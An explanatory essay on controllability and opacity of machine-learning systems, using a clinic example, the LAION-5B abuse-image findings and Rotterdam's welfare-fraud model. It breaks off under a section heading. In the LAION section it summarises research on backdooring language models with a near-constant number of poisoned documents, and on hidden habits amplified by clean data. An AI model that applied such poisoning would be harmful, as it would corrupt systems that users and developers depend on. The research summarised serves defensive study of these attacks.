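# Controllability of Algorithms That Process Very Large Data Sets, and Why It Is an Ethical Problem

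## What it means to control an algorithm that learns from large data sets

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output. Programmers write the rules of some algorithms themselves, but in machine learning the computer derives the rules from many past examples. Over the past fifteen years or so, organisations have come to use machine-learning algorithms widely. Banks use them to grade borrowers, hospitals to plan care, welfare offices to decide whom to investigate, and social media companies to choose what each user sees.

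The controllability of an algorithm that learns from large data sets is the degree to which people can foresee, inspect, stop and correct what it does. Any machine raises the question of control, but the engineer who designed a boiler can usually explain why it overheated. When a system that learned from millions of records decides who gets a loan, an applicant who is refused often cannot find out why. The official who relied on the system may not know either, and the company that built it may be unable to tell them. The ethical problem is whether this is acceptable and who should be able to do something about it.

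### A written rule and a learned model

Suppose a clinic loses time to patients who miss appointments, and wants to double-book the slots most likely to go unused. The manager could write a rule to double-book anyone who missed two appointments in the past year. Patients can read that rule, object to it and work out in advance whether it will apply to them.

The clinic could instead use machine learning. It would gather records of, say, 50,000 past appointments, each with the facts staff knew beforehand (the patient's age, the distance from home, the hour, earlier absences) and a label of 1 if the patient missed the appointment or 0 if she came. These records are the training data. The software uses them to build a model, a mathematical function that takes the facts about a new appointment and returns a score, here a number between 0 and 1.

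Nobody writes that function out by hand. Its behaviour depends on weights, numbers that set how much each piece of information counts, and training means adjusting the weights until the scores fit the past. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple units that pass weighted information to one another. The weights start at some initial values. For each training example the software computes a loss, a measure of how far the score lies from the truth. A common choice is the squared difference:

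loss = (label − score)²

A missed appointment gives a loss of 0.09 with a score of 0.7, and 0.64 with a score of 0.2. The software averages the losses over the training data, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many times (a method called gradient descent). The developers then try the finished model on examples they held back from training (the test set), and usually put it to use if it does well.

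Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the clinic acts. Suppose patients will miss 100 of next month's 1,000 appointments. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags 150 appointments, and patients miss 60 of them. The other 90 are false positives, appointments the system flags wrongly, and those patients arrive to find somebody else in their slot and have to wait. If the manager lowers the threshold to 0.15, the system flags 300 appointments and catches 85 of the misses, but the false positives rise to 215. The clinic fills 25 more empty slots, and 125 more patients have to wait. However much data the clinic has, the manager must still choose between the two thresholds by judging whose time matters, and the patients will probably never hear about the choice.

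### Four abilities, and who has them

Foreseeing means knowing roughly, before the system is used on anyone, whom it will flag, how often it will be wrong, and whether its errors will affect some patients more than others. The developer has an initial advantage because it holds the test set, but the clinic knows its own patients and the developer may not. A patient can hardly foresee a score, although she could foresee the effect of the written rule.

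Inspection comes afterwards and can cover the whole system or a single decision. A developer can examine the model's internals. A clinic that bought the model may see only the scores, a regulator sees what the law entitles it to demand, and a patient sees only the effects, such as a crowded waiting room.

Stopping the system is often technically the simplest of the four. The clinic can switch it off, the developer can withdraw it if it runs on the developer's own computers, and a regulator with the right powers can order either to do so. A patient can avoid the system by finding another clinic, if there is one.

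Correction covers two tasks that are easy to confuse: repairing the system so that it makes fewer errors, and remedying the harm it has done to someone. The developer can retrain the model on better records, but only the clinic can restore a patient's lost appointment. The patient may also know a fact that would change the outcome, such as that she has moved next door to the clinic, but this helps only if someone is available to listen to her.

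Engineers work with a narrower idea of control. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, April 2024) is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write voluntary international standards. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller "intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The system must be able to represent its states (internal parameters or observable characteristics) to the controller well enough for the controller to act. It must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system that can no longer accept or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed, is in what the specification calls an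 "out of control state".

Of the four abilities, the condition about states covers much of inspection, and the condition about instructions covers stopping and the technical half of correction. Foresight is harder to match to either condition. The specification takes its meaning of "control" from engineering, where it means monitoring the output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. This works for a thermostat because everyone knows what temperature to expect. But clinic staff don't know what score to expect for a forty-year-old who lives six kilometres away and has a Tuesday appointment. If they did, they would not need the model. They can expect patients to miss about one appointment in ten overall, and they can notice when the flags drift far from that total. So people can still control a system in the aggregate when they can't control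 it in the single case.

ISO/IEC defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", which may be a second piece of software, and the specification deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge. Patients are not authorised to do anything. The clinic's system could therefore satisfy both conditions, with a screen that shows every score and a switch that works, while no patient could learn why she was waiting or get anyone to reconsider. This is not a defect in a document for engineers, which describes controllability only as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The specification also takes into account the cost of control, meaning the resources it uses and its side effects on the world outside. Switching off the clinic's system, for example, would bring back the empty slots.

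### Three kinds of opacity

Inspection becomes difficult sooner than the other abilities. Opacity means that people cannot tell how or why a system reached its output. Discussions of it usually start with *How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which separates three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or follow a statistical method. And even for a skilled reader with full access, a learned model combines its inputs in ways that do not match how people reason. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) called these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and pointed out that earlier debate had often failed to distinguish them. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one source may leave the others in place, as when a law makes a company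 disclose a model that still does not match human reasoning, or when people trained in statistics still have no access to the company's files.

The size of the data makes each of them worse, in a different way.

Evidence suggests that secrecy about the largest models is growing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that had not been assessed before. But most companies in both editions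 also scored lower, with Meta falling by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

A willing company may also have less to disclose than one would think. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, cites research into data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, and points out that buyers often cannot trace an item of data to its original source. This is partly because of trade secrecy, but also because the firms that collect data are often not the firms that sell it, and because sellers mix computed guesses with genuine records. A very large data set assembled through this market may therefore have nobody who remembers where it came from, as the owner of a small one would.

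Large data sets also change the problem of lack of skill. A patient who cannot read code can ask someone who can to explain the clinic's written rule, but even a trained expert does not have time to read millions of records. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects to Burrell's word "illiteracy" on similar grounds, arguing that a system may be understandable in principle and still be more than any human can take in. Large training sets and the number of weights and connections in a model make this practical opacity very high and perhaps insurmountable. Some scholars recommend better public education in computing and data, which would help people ask more precise questions but would not help them read the records.

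The mismatch with human reasoning is the hardest of the three to picture. If the clinic records 200 yes-or-no facts about each appointment, those facts form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. A neural network can give weight to combinations like these, such as a new telephone number, a Tuesday slot and a referral from one particular doctor. In a set of 50,000 appointments, most of the rarer combinations appear too seldom for the model to learn much from them, but in a set of 50 million, many appear often enough. More data therefore lets developers fit finer patterns. The finer these patterns are, the less they resemble reasons a receptionist would give, so even seeing every weight in the model would not answer the patient's question.

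Stein and Raidl locate the difficulty in the training process rather than in the finished model. They use the term "learning opacity" to mean that even designers who can watch every weight change during training may not understand why the process went as it did. They treat training as a complex system, like those studied in physics and biology, and identify three features that make it hard to understand. First, small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different results, just as a tiny push decides which way a ball rolls from the peak of a roof. Second, training involves feedback, since each adjustment works on weights that earlier adjustments produced. Third, the path depends on the training data, and even the order in which the examples arrive can matter, as *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes. Removing these features would change how such systems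 learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual, and it leaves room for coarser kinds of understanding that researchers could still reach.

Other papers have added to Burrell's list. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes "update opacity", which arises when a developer replaces a model with a version trained on newer data and users lose the sense they had of how it behaved. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. "Shallow" opacity depends on who holds power, "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity concerns the information that the data contain and whether conclusions about it hold up once new methods or more data arrive. Of the three, deep opacity affects foresight the most. The clinic's appointment records reveal little today, but if they are combined in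 five years with pharmacy purchases, they might reveal who is pregnant or who is drinking, and nobody who agreed to the collection could have known that.

Opacity takes away less control than the phrase "black box" suggests. Tsamados and colleagues observe that outcomes need not be opaque even when the learning is, because developers can change the training settings and test the results without following each step in between. According to ISO/IEC, controllability can be important precisely for systems whose techniques do not allow a full explanation. Opacity hardly affects the ability to switch a system off. It most impairs the inspection of individual cases, and therefore the patient's chance of having her own case put right. Tsamados and colleagues also cite a warning from the business ethicist Kirsten Martin that if difficulty of explanation becomes an excuse, organisations gain a reason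 to build complicated systems.

### A map of the ethical concerns

Opacity is only one of the things that can go wrong. In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and four colleagues reviewed the scholarly debate on the ethics of algorithms and grouped it into six concerns. Later writers have relied heavily on these categories. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, for example, uses them. The clinic examples here are invented.

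| Concern | What it can lead to | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | Unjustified action | The score rests on a correlation that holds on average and may not hold for this patient |
| Inscrutable evidence | Opacity | Nobody can connect the patient's score with facts about her |
| Misguided evidence | Unwanted bias | The training data come from a year of bus strikes, so patients without cars look unreliable |
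| Unfair outcomes | Discrimination | Patients from poorer districts do most of the waiting |
| Transformative effects | Loss of autonomy and of privacy | Patients tell the staff less, because anything they mention may feed the score |
| Traceability | Unclear moral responsibility | The clinic blames the supplier, and the supplier blames the records |

The three concerns about evidence are epistemic, meaning they are about whether anyone knows enough to act. Unfair outcomes and transformative effects are moral concerns about the action itself and can arise even when the evidence is sound. Traceability belongs to both groups because people have to find the cause of a harm before they can say who should answer for it.

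Tsamados and colleagues, who include members of the original team, wrote the 2020–2021 update. They searched for publications from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 papers, and read 118 of them in full along with 37 further articles and books. They kept the six categories, updated the literature under each, and added a theme that the original map had not explicitly captured, the use of algorithms for socially good ends. The disagreement about fairness had also become clearer. One reviewed paper lists up to 21 definitions of the word, many of which conflict.

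In the update, Tsamados and colleagues reject the idea that inconclusive evidence would become stronger if the algorithm only had enough data. "More data" can mean more appointments or more facts about each appointment. More appointments reduce errors due to chance, but more facts about each one tend to increase them. An algorithm that tests 1,000 irrelevant facts against attendance, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, will find about 50 that seem to matter. Extra records also do not correct systematic errors in a data set. If the bus strikes distort the figures for a whole year, a fuller file on that year contains the same distortion.

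The review's example of a misleading pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined. Suppose the clinic has two branches, with 1,000 morning and 1,000 evening appointments between them. Patients miss 6.5% of the morning appointments and 16.6% of the evening ones, so evenings look riskier. But the city branch holds 900 of the evening appointments and 100 of the morning ones, and its patients miss 20% of mornings and 18% of evenings. At the suburban branch, patients miss 5% of mornings and 4% of evenings. Attendance is therefore slightly better in the evening at both branches. A model that isn't told which branch each appointment belongs to will probably learn that evenings are worse, and ten times as many records of the same sort would only make that error look more certain.

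The update also covers two problems that bear directly on control. The first is "agency laundering", a term from Alan Rubel and colleagues for the wrong that people commit when they distance themselves from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm. The second, which the review lists among the limits on users' autonomy, is the lack of any power to appeal against an outcome. The map as a whole is a catalogue of harms, and the four abilities are a more useful guide to what a clinic manager or a patient could do.

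### Why anyone should want control

Writers who want more control over such systems make, broadly, four moral arguments. First, people are owed reasons for decisions that seriously affect them. Second, someone must answer for the harm a system does. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because nobody could foresee or control it. Third, the burdens of error must be fairly shared. Fourth, power over people must be legitimate, and useful results alone do not make it so. Sparks and Jayaram examine what they call "rule by automation" and whether freedom from domination, or equality among citizens, might require some human discretion in how officials apply the law. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a clinic could give every patient an honest explanation and still make only the poor wait.

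One objection to all of them is that human judgment is opaque too. Before it bought any software, the clinic presumably had a receptionist who double-booked the patients she thought unreliable. She kept no record of her reasons. If asked, she might give reasons that were sincere but wrong, and nobody could run her judgment again with one fact changed to see whether the patient's accent had made the difference. Anyone with access to a model can run that test in seconds. A developer can also repair one model for every clinic that uses it, whereas the habits of a hundred receptionists change slowly if at all. But a faulty model also repeats its fault in every clinic at once, while prejudices vary from one receptionist to another. Sparks and Jayaram themselves name the growing awareness of human failings as one of the pressures on governments to automate.

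People disagree about whether it is a double standard to demand more of machines than of people. One answer, proposed by the computer scientist Reuben Binns in 2018, is that algorithmic decisions should withstand the same public scrutiny that human decisions would receive. Tsamados and colleagues report finding this answer in many other writers. It holds both to one standard, but that standard is demanding only where somebody was scrutinising the human decisions, and nobody checked the receptionist's decisions at the clinic.

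## LAION-5B: a training set too large to inspect

People who want to scrutinise a learned model can start with its training data. One person could read all 50,000 of the clinic's appointment records in a few weeks. LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion pairs, each made up of a link to a picture on the web and a short text about it. LAION (the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit research organisation, released it in March 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, trained their model on parts of it. Anyone could download the whole list, so deliberate secrecy, the first of Burrell's kinds of opacity, did not prevent inspection. Yet the list had been public for 21 months when researchers at Stanford University reported, in December 2023, that some of its links led to images of child sexual abuse.

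### How software chose the pictures

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they assembled the list from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Their software searched the code of each page for pictures with "alt-text", the description that website owners attach for blind visitors and search engines. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the pictures and discarded tiny files and very short texts.

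A model called CLIP, made by the company OpenAI, did most of the selecting. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector) and does the same with a text. The software then measured how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the picture's vector and b is the text's. The result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs. These thresholds test only whether the text fits the picture, so an illegal picture passes if its text describes it accurately. LAION ran a separate CLIP-based filter for illegal content. It also tagged pornography but left most of it in so that researchers could study it. People checked samples and statistics, but nobody looked through the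 whole list. LAION chose the contents of this open data set using CLIP, although OpenAI has never published the 400 million pairs on which it trained that model.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly advised people to use the list only for academic research, and wrote that nobody should put a model trained on the uncurated list into production. In the same paper, they counted Stable Diffusion among the list's successful uses. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, had helped pay for the list. The advice was not binding, because LAION had released the list under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

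### Matching against lists of known files

The Stanford investigation relied mainly on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that can be used to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have identified, and a computer can check a data set against such a list without anyone opening a picture. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarises how a picture looks, so it can also recognise a resized copy.

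Either way, matching finds only what somebody has already found, reported and catalogued. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) therefore also used classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories) and searched for pictures whose vectors lay close to one another. Together these methods produced many new candidates for outside organisations to verify. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, nobody on the team viewed abuse content, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team counted 3,226 suspected instances, of which outsiders confirmed 1,008.

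LAION withdrew the list at once and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first, so that it can act before others exploit the flaw. However, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material as early as 2021. They had built filters against it, but some still got through.

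In August 2024 LAION reissued the list as Re-LAION-5B. British and Canadian child-protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed in 2023 for its own pictures and removed 2,236 links. The British list of 2.2 million hashes matched 18 of them and the Canadian list of 14 million matched 1,129, so the result depended heavily on whose list LAION used. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then. This is a reasonable bound on working links to catalogued files, but not on abuse images that no organisation has catalogued, and exact matching may also have missed altered copies.

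LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that a classifier had scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and whose text contained suspicious keywords, or roughly 29,000 pairs for every matched link. A false positive at the clinic left a patient waiting, but here it removes only one harmless picture out of billions, so LAION could accept a great many. The extra removals also helped people with old copies, who needed to know what to delete, because a list of only the 2,236 matched links would have been a directory of illegal material. They can instead compare the old list with the new one and delete everything that was removed, while the matched links stay hidden among millions of others.

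### The arithmetic of looking

Could people have found the links simply by checking a sample? With 2,236 among 5.85 billion, the chance that a randomly chosen link is one of them is about one in 2.6 million. Call this chance p. The chance that a random sample of n links contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

For a sample of one million, pn is 0.38 and the result is 0.32. Inspectors who checked a million pictures would therefore find nothing about two times in three, and might well report that the data set was clean. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 7.8 million, or about 17 million if only the 1,008 confirmed links count.

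The same random sample of a million pictures would be large enough to measure a common problem. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged about 3% of the images as pornographic or sexualised, and the sample would measure a share of that size to within about 0.03 percentage points. Sampling works well for estimating how much of something a data set holds, but finding one rare item does not help to find the other 2,235.

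Removing all these images by eye would require looking at every picture in the data set. At one picture a second, a person working without sleep would need about 185 years. A thousand people working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could finish in about ten months, so a rich company could in principle pay for it. But one second is too short to judge a doubtful picture, and the reviewers would be looking for images that are illegal in most countries and distressing to see.

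### Whether so few items matter

Every copy of these pictures matters to the children in them, whatever a model learns from it. The Stanford researchers, quoted by 404 Media, wrote that the images probably had some influence on the model's output, though not necessarily a drastic one. They also saw a problem in repeated copies of the same picture, which reinforce the images of particular victims.

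Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples in training data, provides evidence that a tiny share of the data can change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

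The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, bigger training sets are easier to attack, because an attacker has more places to plant them. Many people had assumed instead that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger training sets safer.

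A backdoor that triggers more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The result also does not show that any 250 unusual items will change a model. The poisoned documents all trained the same behaviour, whereas rare items that reach a data set by accident may have little in common.

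Checking items one at a time may fail even if every item is inspected. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and this copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Repeating the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of training steps did not have this effect.

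Their explanation is that the original lists leave the cause ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always appear together, and training tends to link the German habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The ordinary lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the habit that the copy picks up:

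L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. The values used here, a = 50 and c = 1,500, are illustrative. With them, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

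The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Given that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. The experiments used small models and almost entirely fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows whether the same thing happens when a company trains a large model from scratch. Enough poisoned data also produced the effect without any clean data. Still, the results undermine the natural plan for a very large data set, which is to check each part separately and assume that the whole is safe if the parts are.

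### Deleting data from a trained model

The models trained on LAION's list remained available after LAION withdrew it. Thiel praised the cleaned version but wanted developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had named as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for eight more months, until the company Runway removed it the day before LAION published the cleaned list.

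Deleting a picture from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Each training step adjusts weights that earlier steps have already adjusted, so no weight in the finished model depends on one picture alone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sure way to remove an example's influence is to train a new model without it. For today's largest models, this is often prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods with a similar guarantee exist, but they mostly suit smaller models or require developers to plan for deletion before training.

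Many techniques presented as "machine unlearning" only suppress an output. Developers may put a filter between the model and the user, or train the model further so that it refuses certain requests, but the influence of the data remains in the weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of that influence. By their test, a model has unlearned part of its training data if it is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that part. Many evaluations check only that the model no longer gives the unwanted answer, so a model can pass by refusing to answer. Rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model slightly further often brings the "forgotten" material back.

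Removal has the opposite weakness, because a model may still produce the kind of image that was left out of its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures with permissive licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the character appears in people's holiday photographs. The Stanford researchers also noted that an image model can combine concepts it has learned separately. Retraining Stable Diffusion without the 2,236 links would therefore end the use of those children's images, but it would not guarantee that the new model could never generate abuse imagery. To prevent that, the developers would also need suppression, which is imperfect.

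### Open data can at least be searched

Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presented the discovery as an extreme example of developers not having, or not sharing, clear records of their training data. LAION did not know everything its list contained, but Thiel could examine the list because LAION had shared it. LAION argues that this is why openness is the safest policy.

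Recent search tools strengthen its case. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages. Like a book's index, it records where each word occurs, so a computer need not reread all the text for each search. Every search took less than two seconds. The paper notes that one earlier study covered only 1% of the files in a Common Crawl collection and another only a million web pages, and that such samples can miss rare clusters of harmful material.

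Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, then indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Apertus, an openly documented Swiss language model. A large data set can therefore be inspected if the inspectors have a supercomputer and know what to look for. Knowing what to look for is the harder condition to meet. For example, someone who searched Clarke's number lists for German words would find none.

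Most commercial developers do not allow even this, because they keep their training data closed. Outsiders, including auditors, can examine only what a company chooses or is obliged to show them. Companies that collected pictures from the same web may well have collected some of the same illegal images. They may also have filtered more carefully than LAION did, but the public cannot check. LAION lost the use of its main data set for eight months because it had published it. A company that publishes nothing avoids that embarrassment, so developers have an incentive to keep their data closed.

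Open data sets are harder to recall. The Stanford Internet Observatory observed that they are difficult to clean when no central authority hosts the data. LAION could take down its own copy and ask others to do the same, whereas a company that holds the only copy can delete it. But the company has to discover the problem first, and far fewer people examine closed data.

### What the people in the data are owed

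LAION did not notify the people whose pictures it listed. Schuhmann and colleagues said that users had consented because the collection respected robots.txt, a file in which website owners specify which pages automated programs should not visit. They conceded that the people in a photograph might never have agreed to its being online. A university office that reviews research on human subjects told them that the project needed no review because the data were public and the researchers did not interact with anyone depicted.

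A robots.txt file records the website owner's decision, which may not be that of the photographer or the person in the photograph. Relying on it also means taking silence as agreement. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines other signs of refusal in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. It estimates from samples that about 122 million pairs carry some form of copyright notice. Among English-language pairs from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from websites whose terms of service prohibit scraping, the automated copying of content. A copyright notice does not forbid every use, and courts may find that training is lawful anyway, but many owners had clearly stated their refusal in places the collecting software did not check.

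Asking everyone who appears in billions of pictures for consent would be impossible. LAION's defenders could argue that if the law required it, only companies with large private collections could study such models. This is a good argument against demanding individual consent for everything, but it does not justify ignoring refusals people have already expressed. The developers of Apertus removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, and replaced the email addresses and bank account numbers they detected with neutral markers. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe these steps as part of ordinary data preparation, so the size of a training set is a weak excuse for not attempting them.

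LAION offered a search tool and a form for requesting removal, but a person had to suspect that her picture was on the list, then find it and ask. Few children would do this. In 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch did it for some of them, reporting 399 links that might expose children's private information. LAION judged that many of the links exposed nothing sensitive, but removed all the matching entries as a precaution.

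European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. According to Bogen and colleagues, it is still disputed whether that right extends to a model already trained on the data. They add that the right remedy depends on the complaint. A filter may satisfy someone who fears that a model will reveal her address, but it does nothing for someone who objects that a company used her photograph without asking. She would need the company to retrain the model without it, and a court might find that disproportionate for one photograph among billions. Leaving the photograph out before training would have taken the company almost no effort, which is a strong reason to check for refusals at that stage.

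## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: scoring welfare recipients for fraud

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank some 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The city had trained the model on the records of only about 13,000 people, a far smaller data set than LAION-5B, yet the people the model flagged could not find out why. In 2019, Amsterdam began work on a system that people would be able to understand. The city tested the system for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applications for about three months and then abandoned it.

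In both cities, a high score led to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty. But investigators may demand bank statements, summon people to the office and visit their homes, where they reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes. In Rotterdam, some people lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors. The Dutch also had recent reasons for distrust. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system, after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

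### How 500 small trees make one score

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of questions about a person, such as whether she is under 30. Each answer sends her down one of two branches until she reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each.

The city trained the software on people it had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deceit. About half had the fraud label, so suppose the software starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. That is 0.5 too low for each person with the fraud label, whose correct score is 1, and 0.5 too high for everyone else. The first tree sorts people with similar errors onto the same leaf. If 60% of the people on one leaf have the fraud label,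 the scores on that leaf are 0.1 too low on average, so the software gives the leaf a small positive number. It then recalculates all the scores, builds a second tree to reduce the remaining errors, and repeats the process until it has 500 trees.

To score someone new, the software runs her through every tree, adds up the numbers on the leaves she reaches, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The usual conversion is

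score = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 0.2 gives 0.55.

A single question in such a model is easy to understand, but there may be as many as 4,500, and the effect of an answer depends on the answers before it. A question about children may follow a question about sex in one tree and a question about debts in another, so having a child can raise one person's score considerably and barely change someone else's. An official therefore can't look up a fixed weight for each of the model's 315 variables.

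Those 315 variables included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, whether she played sports, and caseworkers' comments on her appearance. A caseworker might note signs of low self-esteem out of concern, but the note could raise the recipient's fraud score.

### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the journalists who analysed the model had sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam gave them a working model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the code behind the charts contained the data, without names or addresses. Outsiders could inspect this system as fully as they did partly because Rotterdam released the data by mistake.

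Lighthouse Reports first compared the scores of actual groups, such as the men and the women in the data. Then it made two copies of the data set, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from sex alone.

The two comparisons gave different results. Women's actual scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only sex changed, so other traits more common among women must have been lowering their scores. With everything else held equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the top tenth, the cut-off for investigation. Parents appeared in the top tenth 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest, but changing everyone's data to make them a parent of one child raised the share in the top tenth by a factor of only 1.09. Most of parents' overrepresentation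 came from traits that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

The effects of different traits also added up. People with poor Dutch, measured across all the language variables together, were 2.22 times as likely to score above the cut-off as people with good Dutch. When Lighthouse Reports gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, they were more than five times as likely to score above it as when everyone had the traits of a single Dutch man.

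Age affected the scores more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have included about 880. The effect of age on the youngest recipients' scores was therefore based on very little evidence.

If young recipients really did break the rules more often, an accurate model would rank them higher, so a higher score is not necessarily a mistake. Lighthouse Reports did not have the fraud labels and could not check whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. Even the labels might not have settled the matter, because investigators find more fraud in the groups they check more. Some labels came from random checks, but others came from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

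### How much the scores helped

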